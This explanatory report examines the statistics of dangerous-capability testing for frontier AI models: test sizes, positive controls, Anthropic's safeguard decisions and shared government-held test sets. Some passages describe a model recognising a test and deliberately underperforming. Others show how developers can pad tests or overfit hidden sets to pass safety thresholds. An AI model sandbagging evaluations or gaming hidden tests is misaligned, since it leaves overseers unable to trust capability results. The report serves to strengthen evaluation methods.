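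The most important difference is in the evidence regulators have for choosing a limit. The FDA knew roughly how many people with diabetes have heart attacks, so it could calculate what a risk ratio of 1.3 would mean for patients. The ICH had records of drugs that had killed people and could check how much each one lengthened the QT interval. No comparable record links a score of 60% on a virology test, or a doubling of novices' success in a laboratory, to the number of attacks that would follow. An AI regulator could copy the statistical form of these rules, but it would have to choose the limit mostly by expert judgment and expect to change it.

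## What if a test cannot reach the minimum, or reaches it only on paper?

A developer may meet even a carefully chosen regulatory limit with a test that reveals little about the model. Another may test in good faith and still fall short because it ran out of experts, participants or time. Better methods can draw more evidence from a small test, but some tests will still be too small, and the regulator must then decide what happens to the model.

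### Ways around a minimum

Suppose a rule clears any model that fails all 60 different items on a test. A model that succeeds on 10% of such items would pass only 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the developer instead writes 12 questions in five wordings each, and the model always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong. The same model would pass 28% of the time, because the 60 answers give only 12 independent results.

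Irrelevant items are harder to catch than near-copies because they differ from one another. Suppose a developer has 40 relevant questions. Its old model answers 20 correctly and its new model answers 28. The new model scores 20 points higher, and the 95% interval for the improvement reaches 41 points. The developer then adds 260 easy questions that both models always answer correctly. The scores become 93% and 96%, the gap shrinks to less than 3 points, and the upper end of the interval falls to about 6. The test now has 300 items and appears to rule out a 10-point improvement, although the answers to the 40 relevant questions have not changed.

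If the model has to score below a fixed mark, the developer would add hard questions instead. A model that gets 24 of 40 relevant questions right scores 60%. Adding 40 obscure questions that it cannot answer lowers its score to 30% (24 of 80), with an upper confidence bound of about 40%, which is below a mark of 50%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats whether a score reflects the intended ability as a question that logically comes before how many questions the test has.

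A developer can meet a detectable-effect rule on paper by choosing the effect size to fit the sample it can afford. With 30 people per group and a 10% success rate without AI, an uplift trial has 80% power to detect a rise to about 41%. A developer that can afford only 60 people could declare a fourfold rise to be the smallest effect that matters. If three people succeed without the model and six with it, the difference is not significant and the developer has followed its plan. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.55 to 7.3, so the trial has not ruled out a fourfold rise. Overestimating the success rate without AI can also make a trial seem more sensitive than it is. Active Site made this mistake unintentionally.

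A test can meet every kind of minimum and still underestimate a model's ability if the testers make too little effort to draw it out. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with good supporting software and 1% without it, a developer that leaves out the software has a 55% chance of seeing 60 failures in a row. Such omissions can be unintentional. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, but it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

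The table shows how well three kinds of rule hold up against each tactic.

| Tactic | Fixed number of items or people | Minimum detectable effect | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | Fails | Works if the calculation allows for similarity | Works if the calculation allows for similarity |
| Irrelevant items | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Choosing a large effect | Works, as there is no effect to choose | Works only if the regulator sets the effect | Works if the regulator sets the limit |
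| Optimistic base rate | Works, as there is no rate to assume | Works only if the developer recalculates from the results | Works, as the bound depends on the results |
| Weak effort to draw out ability | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An upper bound guards against the most tactics because it depends on the test results rather than the developer's prior assumptions. To stop padding, a regulator would have to approve the pool of items the developer samples from, and could also ask for separate results on each topic.

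Testing effort is harder to regulate. Anthropic's rule was once to spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped this figure in 2024 because specific methods may become outdated, and instead required testers to match the effort it expected from attackers. The new requirement is a better aim than a fixed percentage, but it is harder to audit.

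In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by giving testers more access than the public gets, such as access to a version without safety training that testers can train further. An attacker with only monitored access would then be unlikely to do better than the testers.

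### Comparing two models item by item

To test whether a new model is more capable than an old one, a developer should give both the same questions and look at where their answers differ. If the old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the new one 60, the 10-point difference is not significant when the developer compares only the totals, as though each model had answered a different set.

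Suppose both models got the same 48 questions right, while the new model alone got 12 right and the old model alone got 2 right. Only the 14 questions on which they differ help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to get any of those 14 right, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. The developer therefore has strong evidence that the new model is better. If the new model alone had got 30 right and the old model alone 20, with the same total scores, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

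Paired results also help a developer show that a new model is not much more capable, which is the claim behind the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. Suppose two models are equally good, both score 50%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the new one is less than 5 percentage points better. The developer needs 1,237 items per model if the models are tested on separate sets, but 248 if they share a set and their results differ on 10% of the items.

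Single answers will rarely agree that often. If items range evenly from impossible to trivial, as in Miller's example, two runs of the *same* model would disagree on a third of them, which raises the requirement to 825 items. Running each item several times reduces this noise.

The developer also has to keep the old model available and test both models with equally good software. If it spends a month getting the best performance out of the old model and only a day on the new one, pairing their results makes a misleading comparison look precise.

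### What mixed models add

Paired comparison uses the fact that some items are hard for both models. A *generalized linear mixed model* extends this idea to many AI models at once. The simplest form gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is the ability minus the difficulty. An AI model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 27% chance when the difficulty is greater by 1. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses a related method to compare search systems, with a term for each query's difficulty that all the systems share.

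*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) applied mixed models to simulated data and to 22 AI models' results on three benchmarks. For estimates of accuracy on all questions similar to those in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the simple average gave the widest confidence intervals. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar scores.

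The gain comes from extra assumptions. Mixed models usually assume that the items' difficulties follow a bell curve, and the simplest version also assumes that items hard for one AI model are hard for the others. A test with 20 textbook questions and 20 questions on tacit laboratory skills could violate both assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, but 40 items provide little data for this.

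The method is also weakest when an AI model fails every item, which is when a safety decision most needs it. The results then show that the AI model's ability is low but not how low, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. A regulator could accept a mixed-model interval for a middling score, but should still ask for the exact upper bound when the AI model fails every item.

Mixed models also estimate each item's difficulty, so an auditor could use them to check whether a developer had padded its test with questions that every model answers correctly. The auditor should not rely on the question writers' difficulty labels for this, because on GPQA-Diamond those labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for AI models.

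A developer can also use the estimates to decide whether to add more questions or repeat each question more times. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others, so a tester would mostly need more questions. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less between questions, and answers to the same question varied more, so repeating questions would help more.

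Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than independent trials with a fixed success rate would, especially when AI models act as agents. Adding a term for the extra variation markedly improved the statistical model's fit on both benchmarks they studied. An interval calculated from ten or twelve runs of a cyber range may therefore be too narrow if it is based on the usual assumption of independent runs with a fixed success rate.

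Scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps, are another source of variation that more test items cannot remove. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 54 AI models, 1,117 tasks and 13 scaffolds. Its statistical model allows for some AI models to work better with certain scaffolds on particular benchmarks, which can change the models' ranking even if their average abilities stay the same. A developer with a fixed budget might learn more from running 50 tasks with each of three scaffolds than 150 tasks with one, particularly if attackers could choose among all three.

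### Tests that separate capable from incapable models

A null result is informative if a capable model would probably have succeeded and an incapable one would not. Kaur's expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one. If the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous beforehand, a failed campaign lowers that chance to 10%.

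Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds of danger:

evidence from one null result = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

Here q₁ is the procedure's success rate against capable models and q₀ is its success rate against incapable ones. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the formula gives 3.17 bits. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary prompt that produces no harmful output gives only about 0.0007 bits, so it takes about 4,400 of them to match one campaign. If three independent campaigns all fail, the odds of danger fall more than 700-fold.

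If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failures provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the more selective campaign provides.

Developers can also use the formula to choose questions. Suppose capable models solve one question 80% of the time and incapable models solve it 5% of the time. Failing it provides 2.25 bits of evidence that a model is incapable. If the rates for another question are 30% and 20%, failing it provides only 0.19 bits. The developer would need about 12 questions like the second to replace the first, but a rule that only counts questions treats the two as equal.

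If a developer tries 500 questions on two or three reference models and keeps the 40 that separate the models best, some of those 40 will have done so by luck. The developer should measure the chosen questions again on models it did not use to select them. The 40 questions may also all concern one skill that the reference models happen to have, so someone has to check that the questions cover the steps an attacker would need.

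### Why a test needs a positive control

To measure the 90% detection rate, testers have to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that number, nobody can judge how strongly a null result suggests that a model lacks the capability.

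The control needs an adequate sample too. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the reference model, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Suppose acceptable models have a 10% success rate. One failed campaign would then cut the odds of danger ninefold if the reference model's true rate were 90%, but would only halve them if it were 55%. With 27 successes in 30, the lower end of the interval is about 73%, and a failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of at least 3.4. Thirty extra campaigns could cost more than the test itself, but the developer can reuse the result for every model it tests the same way.

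Testers also have to run the procedure on models that lack the capability, to estimate how often it raises a false alarm. If they can only put an upper limit on that rate, they can still use Kaur's formula to calculate a cautious minimum for the strength of the evidence.

Cybersecurity tests already have controls. GPT-6.2 Astra has solved Zero Energy, so a developer whose model fails it can't claim that the task is impossible. For biological weapons, nobody can confirm that a model has the full capability by letting someone use it to build a weapon. As a control, testers might instead use a model that helped novices in an uplift trial with harmless substitutes, or train a model on the relevant material. The trained model would be a poor control if it had memorised the answers, because it would pass even a badly run test.

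Even with a good control, a model that recognises a test may deliberately do worse, while the control does its best. The procedure's success rate, measured on the control, would then be too high for the model being tested, and the null result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### What Anthropic did when it could not rule a capability out

Anthropic had to make this decision in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. It needed to determine whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If so, Anthropic's policy required "ASL-3" safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights.

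Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at some tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, though it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution and continued testing.

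*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. An inconclusive test therefore could not justify weaker protection. Anthropic could later remove the safeguards if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Several things made it fairly easy for Anthropic to be cautious. It had begun preparing the safeguards after Sonnet 3.7, so it didn't have to hold the model back while it built them. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, added moderate computing costs, and allowed exemptions for vetted organisations. The decision would have been much harder for a company with no safeguards ready.

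Anthropic's current framework, version 3.4, is less specific about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as the latest version on 2 December. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so it no longer needs a new test result, null or positive, to justify them. Its industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely.

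The policy does not specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks the field is moving too fast. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. A reader of the policy therefore cannot tell whether a trial with eight people per group could be part of a strong argument.

Anthropic has also used a milder default. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This default is sensible when the precaution is a document, which takes little work and blocks no users.

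### Four consequences for a test that stays too small

A regulator could copy Anthropic's 2025 rule and treat the threshold as crossed until the developer shows otherwise. This would give developers a good reason to pay for larger tests. But some would accept the safeguards and skip the test to save money, and regulators would then learn less about what the models can do.

Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that AI development should stop if developers cannot justify the assumptions behind their tests. They think developers cannot currently justify many of those assumptions. Together, these positions would halt much of frontier AI work. That may be the right response to the risks they describe, but a regulator should make that decision openly, not through a rule about sample sizes.

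A safety margin is more gradual because it requires the developer to stay further below the threshold when its test is less precise. One reading of the EU Code would require this. The regulator can calculate the margin needed to cover sampling error, but not the extra margin needed to cover weak testing methods or later improvements to the model. Anthropic's first policy set a buffer of six times the model's scale. The company later found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and it dropped the figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough to support one.

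The third option is to let the developer release the model with monitoring and a deadline, much as the FDA let diabetes drugs reach patients before their final heart trials. For example, a developer could release a model after 59 trials without a success, then have 90 days to reach 299 trials. If the developer missed the deadline or the model succeeded too often, the developer would have to add safeguards or withdraw it.

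Monitoring can find real misuse that a test would miss. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Nobody knows how many similar users the company missed. Monitoring is also unsuitable for models with public weights.

Finally, the developer could disclose that its test was too small. This takes almost no effort and would be enough if the developer already applied the strongest relevant safeguards. If the developer uses the null result to justify weaker safeguards, disclosure warns the public that the evidence is inadequate but does not make it stronger.

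Kaur's rule for weighing mistakes helps in choosing between them. If a false negative is 100 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. If the precaution is so burdensome that the ratio is only 5, the chance has to exceed about 17%. A test that is too small barely changes the estimate of that chance, so the regulator would have to rely mostly on what it believed beforehand. This favours a strict default where the safeguards are narrow and easy to remove, and a milder one where the only precaution is to stop the release.

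### The case against strict defaults

Strict defaults restrict many harmless models. For example, a 40-item test can fail to clear a model whose true score is 10 points below the threshold. The developer then has to pay for more items, wait for another trial or add safeguards that the model doesn't need. A laboratory trial can take longer than the time between two model releases, so some models would be provisionally restricted for their whole useful life.

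Safeguards also block useful work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers, which reduced diverted biology queries by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

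Anthropic's own tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone trying to make a weapon, so this was not a case of an inconclusive test. The blocked questions were a drawback of safeguards that protected against a real danger. On a harmless model, the same safeguards would have had that drawback and no benefit. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

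But the 85% reduction weakens the objection, because it suggests that much of the harm to legitimate users came from a crude first version. Exemptions can also help. Anthropic's system lets vetted organisations avoid some of the blocks, although a student or a scientist without a recognised employer would find it harder to qualify.

Competition is another argument against strict rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious objection to a voluntary commitment but a weaker one to a law that applies to every developer in a large market, though developers elsewhere could still gain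 an advantage.

A strict default also provides no protection if the safeguards are not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. Regulators who accept safeguards in place of a larger test would therefore have to check that the safeguards are running for everyone they are supposed to cover.

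## Could governments hold test sets that all developers share?

A government could pay for one large set of test items, keep it secret and test every developer's models on it. Reusing the same items would give each developer evidence from thousands of items for roughly the cost of writing a few hundred. But repeated use makes the items less useful, because each reported score reveals a little about the set, and developers may be able to read the questions in their own logs. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all built parts of such a system. The longest-running example tests face-recognition software.

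### How a shared set would work

The body that holds the test items can have others write them. NIST worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, on a set of chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject, experts put together 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In July 2026 NIST also launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside researchers can contribute data that developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Its first tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, but a dangerous-capability test could recruit contributors in the same way.

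Dividing the writing among many experts limits how much any one of them can leak. If 30 experts each write 100 items of a 3,000-item test set, a dishonest expert can reveal about 3% of it.

Testers usually send their questions over the internet to the developer's servers, as any customer would. The developer keeps control of its model, but its servers receive every question. Alternatively, the developer can give the public body a copy of the model to run on its own computers. This keeps the questions secret, but the developer has to trust a government with its most valuable asset.

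The public body should also do the scoring, because otherwise the developer would need the answers. The AI Security Institute grades open-ended answers with language models that follow experts' marking schemes, and calibrates these graders against human scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. If the grading model runs on a developer's servers, that developer receives the marking schemes. The public body could avoid this by running an open-weight grader itself. It could also use "active evaluation", which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) describes as a way to get precise results from fewer expert labels. A program picks the answers whose grades would reduce the uncertainty most, and experts grade only those.

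The public body then has to decide how much to tell the developer. Results for each question would help the developer most in fixing its safeguards but would also reveal the most about the test. AISI wants to share enough for developers to trust its results and act on them, without revealing its full methods.

### What one large set would cost each developer

At the earlier estimate of $1,430 per virology question, a developer would pay $428,000 to write the 299 questions needed to show a success rate below 1%. If eight developers each wrote their own set, they would pay $3.4 million in total. For about a quarter more, $4.3 million in total or $535,000 each, they could share a set of 2,995 questions and show success rates below 0.1%.

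This assumes that every model can take the whole test. If developers can read the questions that their models receive, the public body should never give a developer the same question twice. It could then divide the 2,995 items into ten tests of 299. Each of the eight developers could take all ten, because questions that one developer has seen are still new to the others if it doesn't pass them on. The set would therefore supply 80 tests at $54,000 each, an eighth of what a fresh test would cost without sharing.

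Models may master the questions before the public body has used all 80 tests. The table shows the cost per test if each of the eight developers releases four models a year.

| Time until the items become too easy | Tests run | Cost of items per test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 | $268,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | $134,000 |
| 2.5 years | 80 | $54,000 |

Even in the first row, a test costs less than writing 299 new questions. But the larger set now provides more tests, each of which can still show only that the success rate is below 1%. The same questions could give each developer one test with a 0.1% limit, ten with a 1% limit or fifty with a 5% limit.

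Testing different models on different questions also makes their results harder to compare, because one model may get easier questions. The public body could give every model some of the same questions, though those questions would stop being useful sooner, or it could adjust for difficulty with the mixed models described earlier.

Sharing cannot make a test large enough for the rarest behaviours. Even 100,000 items, which would cost $143 million, would be too few. Kaur argues that for these behaviours the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

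### What governments have in late 2026

AISI uses its own private question sets, hacking challenges and cyber ranges. It plans its work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, AISI adds experts and specially adapted methods for another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments can include an uplift trial and take several weeks. To save time, AISI designs and approves its tests and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to the model.

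The American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 before taking its current name. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Its 2025 mandate includes developing and running evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

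In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told agencies to create a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. The order gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

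Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", according to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. The release to partners could come well before the public release, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

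Thirty days is enough for AISI's first two tiers but not for a three-month laboratory trial like Active Site's. It is also tight for long agent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy range took a median of 15.4 hours. At that length, one copy of the range could host 46 runs in 30 days. Showing a success rate below 5% takes 59 runs without a success, so testers would need to run several copies at once. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of a model, but it regards how similar the two versions must be as an unsolved question.

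The European Commission buys biological tests from SecureBio and other suppliers, but it also needs access to the models. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to access Mythos, which had launched in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A week later, Germany decided to set up its own AI security institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

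Governments have published little about the size of their tests. AISI has described individual cyber ranges and the number of runs on each. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the White House has not released the framework for using it, as CBS News reported. DualChem is unusual because it is known to have 600 questions, which allows its precision to be calculated. Models generally score around 50%, and at that score the margin of error is 4 points either way. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between two models. A smaller difference could be enough because both models answer the same questions.

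DualChem also shows how quickly sharing spreads the cost of a test set. Scale has already run about 30 frontier models on it, so if its questions cost as much as the virology ones, the cost is about $29,000 per model. But if Scale reached the private models through their ordinary online interfaces, the developers' servers have now received all 600 questions.

### What face-recognition tests get right

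NIST has measured AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint matching. Its face-recognition tests are the closest existing model for a shared government-held test set. One evaluation used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, 3.2 million webcam images, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million pictures by journalists and amateur photographers, according to NIST. Developers cannot use the portraits to train or test their software. The journalists' and amateurs' pictures are less secret because they came from the internet (NIST, 2020).

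In NIST's face recognition test, developers send NIST their programs instead of receiving the test images. NIST first runs each program on a few sample images to check that it behaves as it did on the developer's computers, then runs the real test on NIST's machines. The program may use only those machines' memory and may not learn from the images. If NIST catches a program trying to contact a server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*).

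A developer may submit only one program every four months. Grother and colleagues say this limit is meant to slow developers in tuning their software to the hidden pictures and to save computing power. The limit still applied in 2025, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

One study covered nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers, according to NIST. Developers don't have to take part, but a NIST result is a basic requirement for many contracts, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Customers can therefore make a voluntary test hard to avoid. The programme is still active, and Biometric Update's *Biometric testing* lists a report from September 2026.

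A dangerous-capability test would be harder to run this way. Governments already collect millions of portraits for visas and police records and know who is in each one, but questions about virus cultures would have to be written for the test. NIST itself would like to test software on selfies and driving licences but lacks the right data, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. A frontier model also needs far more hardware than a face-matching program, and agent tasks require tools and networks that NIST's rules would forbid.

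### How reported scores wear out a hidden set

A developer can learn about the answers to a hidden test from its scores, without seeing the questions. Suppose a test has 300 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. Some sheets will score slightly above 50% by luck and others slightly below. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then makes a new sheet using the most common answer to each question. The new sheet will score about 68%, but the person would still score only about 50% on new questions.

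In a safety test, a developer may want a low score. It could submit ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 50%, and release the one that scores lowest. If chance affects each version's score independently, the lowest score will average about 4 points below the true score on a 300-item test and about 12 points below it on a 40-item test. This can happen even if the developer sincerely believes that the lowest-scoring version is the safest.

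The damage depends on how much each result reveals. If the developer has received k earlier results, each with r possible values, there are r^k possible histories, and each could lead it to submit a different model next. A standard statistical argument gives a margin that holds with 95% confidence whichever history occurs:

margin = √[(k ln r + ln 40) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent items. An exact score on 300 items has 301 possible values, while a pass-or-fail result has only two. The table shows the margin for a developer's eleventh test on the same items.

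| What the developer learned from the first ten tests | 300 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Pass or fail each time | 13.3 points | 4.2 points |
| The exact score each time | 31.8 points | 11.8 points |

These worst cases assume that a developer uses every result as cleverly as possible. Real developers seem to distort scores much less. Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined more than 100 public Kaggle competitions and found little sign that repeated submissions had made scores misleading. But Kaggle usually ranks the finalists on a second hidden set, so competitors who tune to the first one hurt their final ranking. A developer that only wants to pass a safety test doesn't have this reason to avoid tuning.

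NIST can publish exact results because its collections are so large. With 12 million pictures and 30 earlier scores, the formula gives a margin of only half a percentage point.

### Two ways to reveal less

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a rule for competitions with a hidden test set. The organiser reports a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old score again, and so learns almost nothing from a small, lucky improvement.

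Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score reported by the Ladder is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. With 300 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 16%. If the organiser reported exact scores, the same increase in submissions could raise the worst-case error about tenfold. However, halving the Ladder's limit takes about eight times as many items, while halving an ordinary margin of error takes about four times as many.

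A safety regulator could apply the rule in reverse. If a developer removed dangerous knowledge from a model and asked for a retest, the regulator would report the new score only if it was, say, at least five points below the lowest one so far. This would prevent the developer from reaching a threshold through a series of tiny changes that happened to lower the score on the hidden questions.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the second method. The developer would first score its model on its own practice questions, and the public body would compare that score with the model's score on the hidden set. If the two were close, the public body would confirm the developer's figure, which reveals very little about the hidden questions. If they differed by more than a set amount, it would report the hidden score with random noise added and count the disagreement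 towards a fixed limit. It would also add noise to the cut-off, so that developers could not work out the hidden score by finding exactly where its replies change. Once the limit was reached, the public body would need new items.

The number of confirmations that such a set can provide grows exponentially with its size, but the number of disagreements grows only with roughly the square of its size. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data with 10,000 records in the hidden set. The labels were random, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary hidden set to choose promising variables, the accuracy measured on that same set was above 60%. With the reusable version, the measured accuracy was about 50%, which is correct.

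The mathematical guarantee holds only with far more than 300 items. It also works best when the practice questions resemble the hidden ones, because otherwise scores on the two sets will often differ, which quickly uses up the budget. A government could publish matching practice questions for cybersecurity or general chemistry, but a realistic practice set for biological weapons could be almost as dangerous to release as the test itself.

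### When the developer can read the questions

The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect a test only if the developer sees nothing but the results. If the questions pass through the developer's servers, it can learn all of them from a single test. It could then train on them deliberately, or by accident if it reused its logs as training data.

AISI therefore thinks it is important for developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. Such a guarantee is hard to check from outside. It also conflicts with other safety work, because developers use logs to catch people who misuse their models.

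Rotating the questions limits the damage from a leak. Suppose a question has a 2% chance of ending up in training data each time a test uses it. If all 32 tests in a year use that question, the chance of at least one leak is 48%. If each test draws one-tenth of the set at random, an average question appears about three times a year, and the chance falls to about 6%. The public body can also retire a question after a fixed number of uses, whether or not it has found a leak. With a limit of four uses, 32 tests of 299 questions each would use up 2,392 questions a year, and replacing them would cost $3.4 million.

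Rotating the items does not keep the test's style and subject secret. After four tests of 299 different items, a developer has seen 40% of a 2,995-item set. It could then train its model to answer similar questions or to refuse them, which could change the model's score on the 60% the developer has not seen.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It could allow a public body to test a developer's model without the developer seeing the questions or the public body seeing the model. The two sides first agree on a testing program. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it, which proves to both sides that it is the one they approved. The developer then supplies the key to its encrypted model, and the public body supplies the key to its encrypted questions. The program runs the test, releases only the agreed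 result, and erases the rest.

Enclaves still require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier designs. They also suit question sets better than cyber ranges, which involve many machines and tools. Most importantly, testers who see only a score cannot tell whether a model lacked the ability or misunderstood the instructions. AISI wants fine-tuning access, versions of the model without safety training, and regular discussions with the developer's staff to draw out a model's full ability. Testers could do that work openly on separate practice items, then run the secret items in the enclave once they had settled on a method.

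### The risks of relying on one public test

If a shared test misses a dangerous skill, it misses that skill in every model. Suppose any test has a 20% chance of omitting a skill that eight developers' models have all acquired. If the developers wrote separate tests with independent gaps, the chance that all eight would miss the skill is about 1 in 400,000. With one shared test, the chance is 1 in 5. The risk for any particular model is 20% either way, but at least one of the separate tests would probably catch the skill, which would alert the other developers. In practice the difference is smaller, because the same few suppliers write many of the tests. A public body can reduce it further by commissioning test items from competing teams. Breadth within a subject also matters, because AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity.

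A model might also learn to recognise a widely used test and deliberately do badly. Kaur points out that adding items would then help little, because all the answers would depend on the same decision to underperform. Varying the format and running some tests through ordinary-looking accounts would make the test harder to recognise.

A shared test set would give thieves a single target. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, and a central store of weapons questions would raise the same concern. But private sets can also be stolen. If each of eight developers had a 1% chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft would be 7.7% a year. That theft would expose a smaller set, though a few hundred questions may be enough to help an attacker. AISI divides its staff into groups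 that see only what they need, uses code names for companies and tests, and has specialists try to break into its systems. A government could also store the questions and answers separately.

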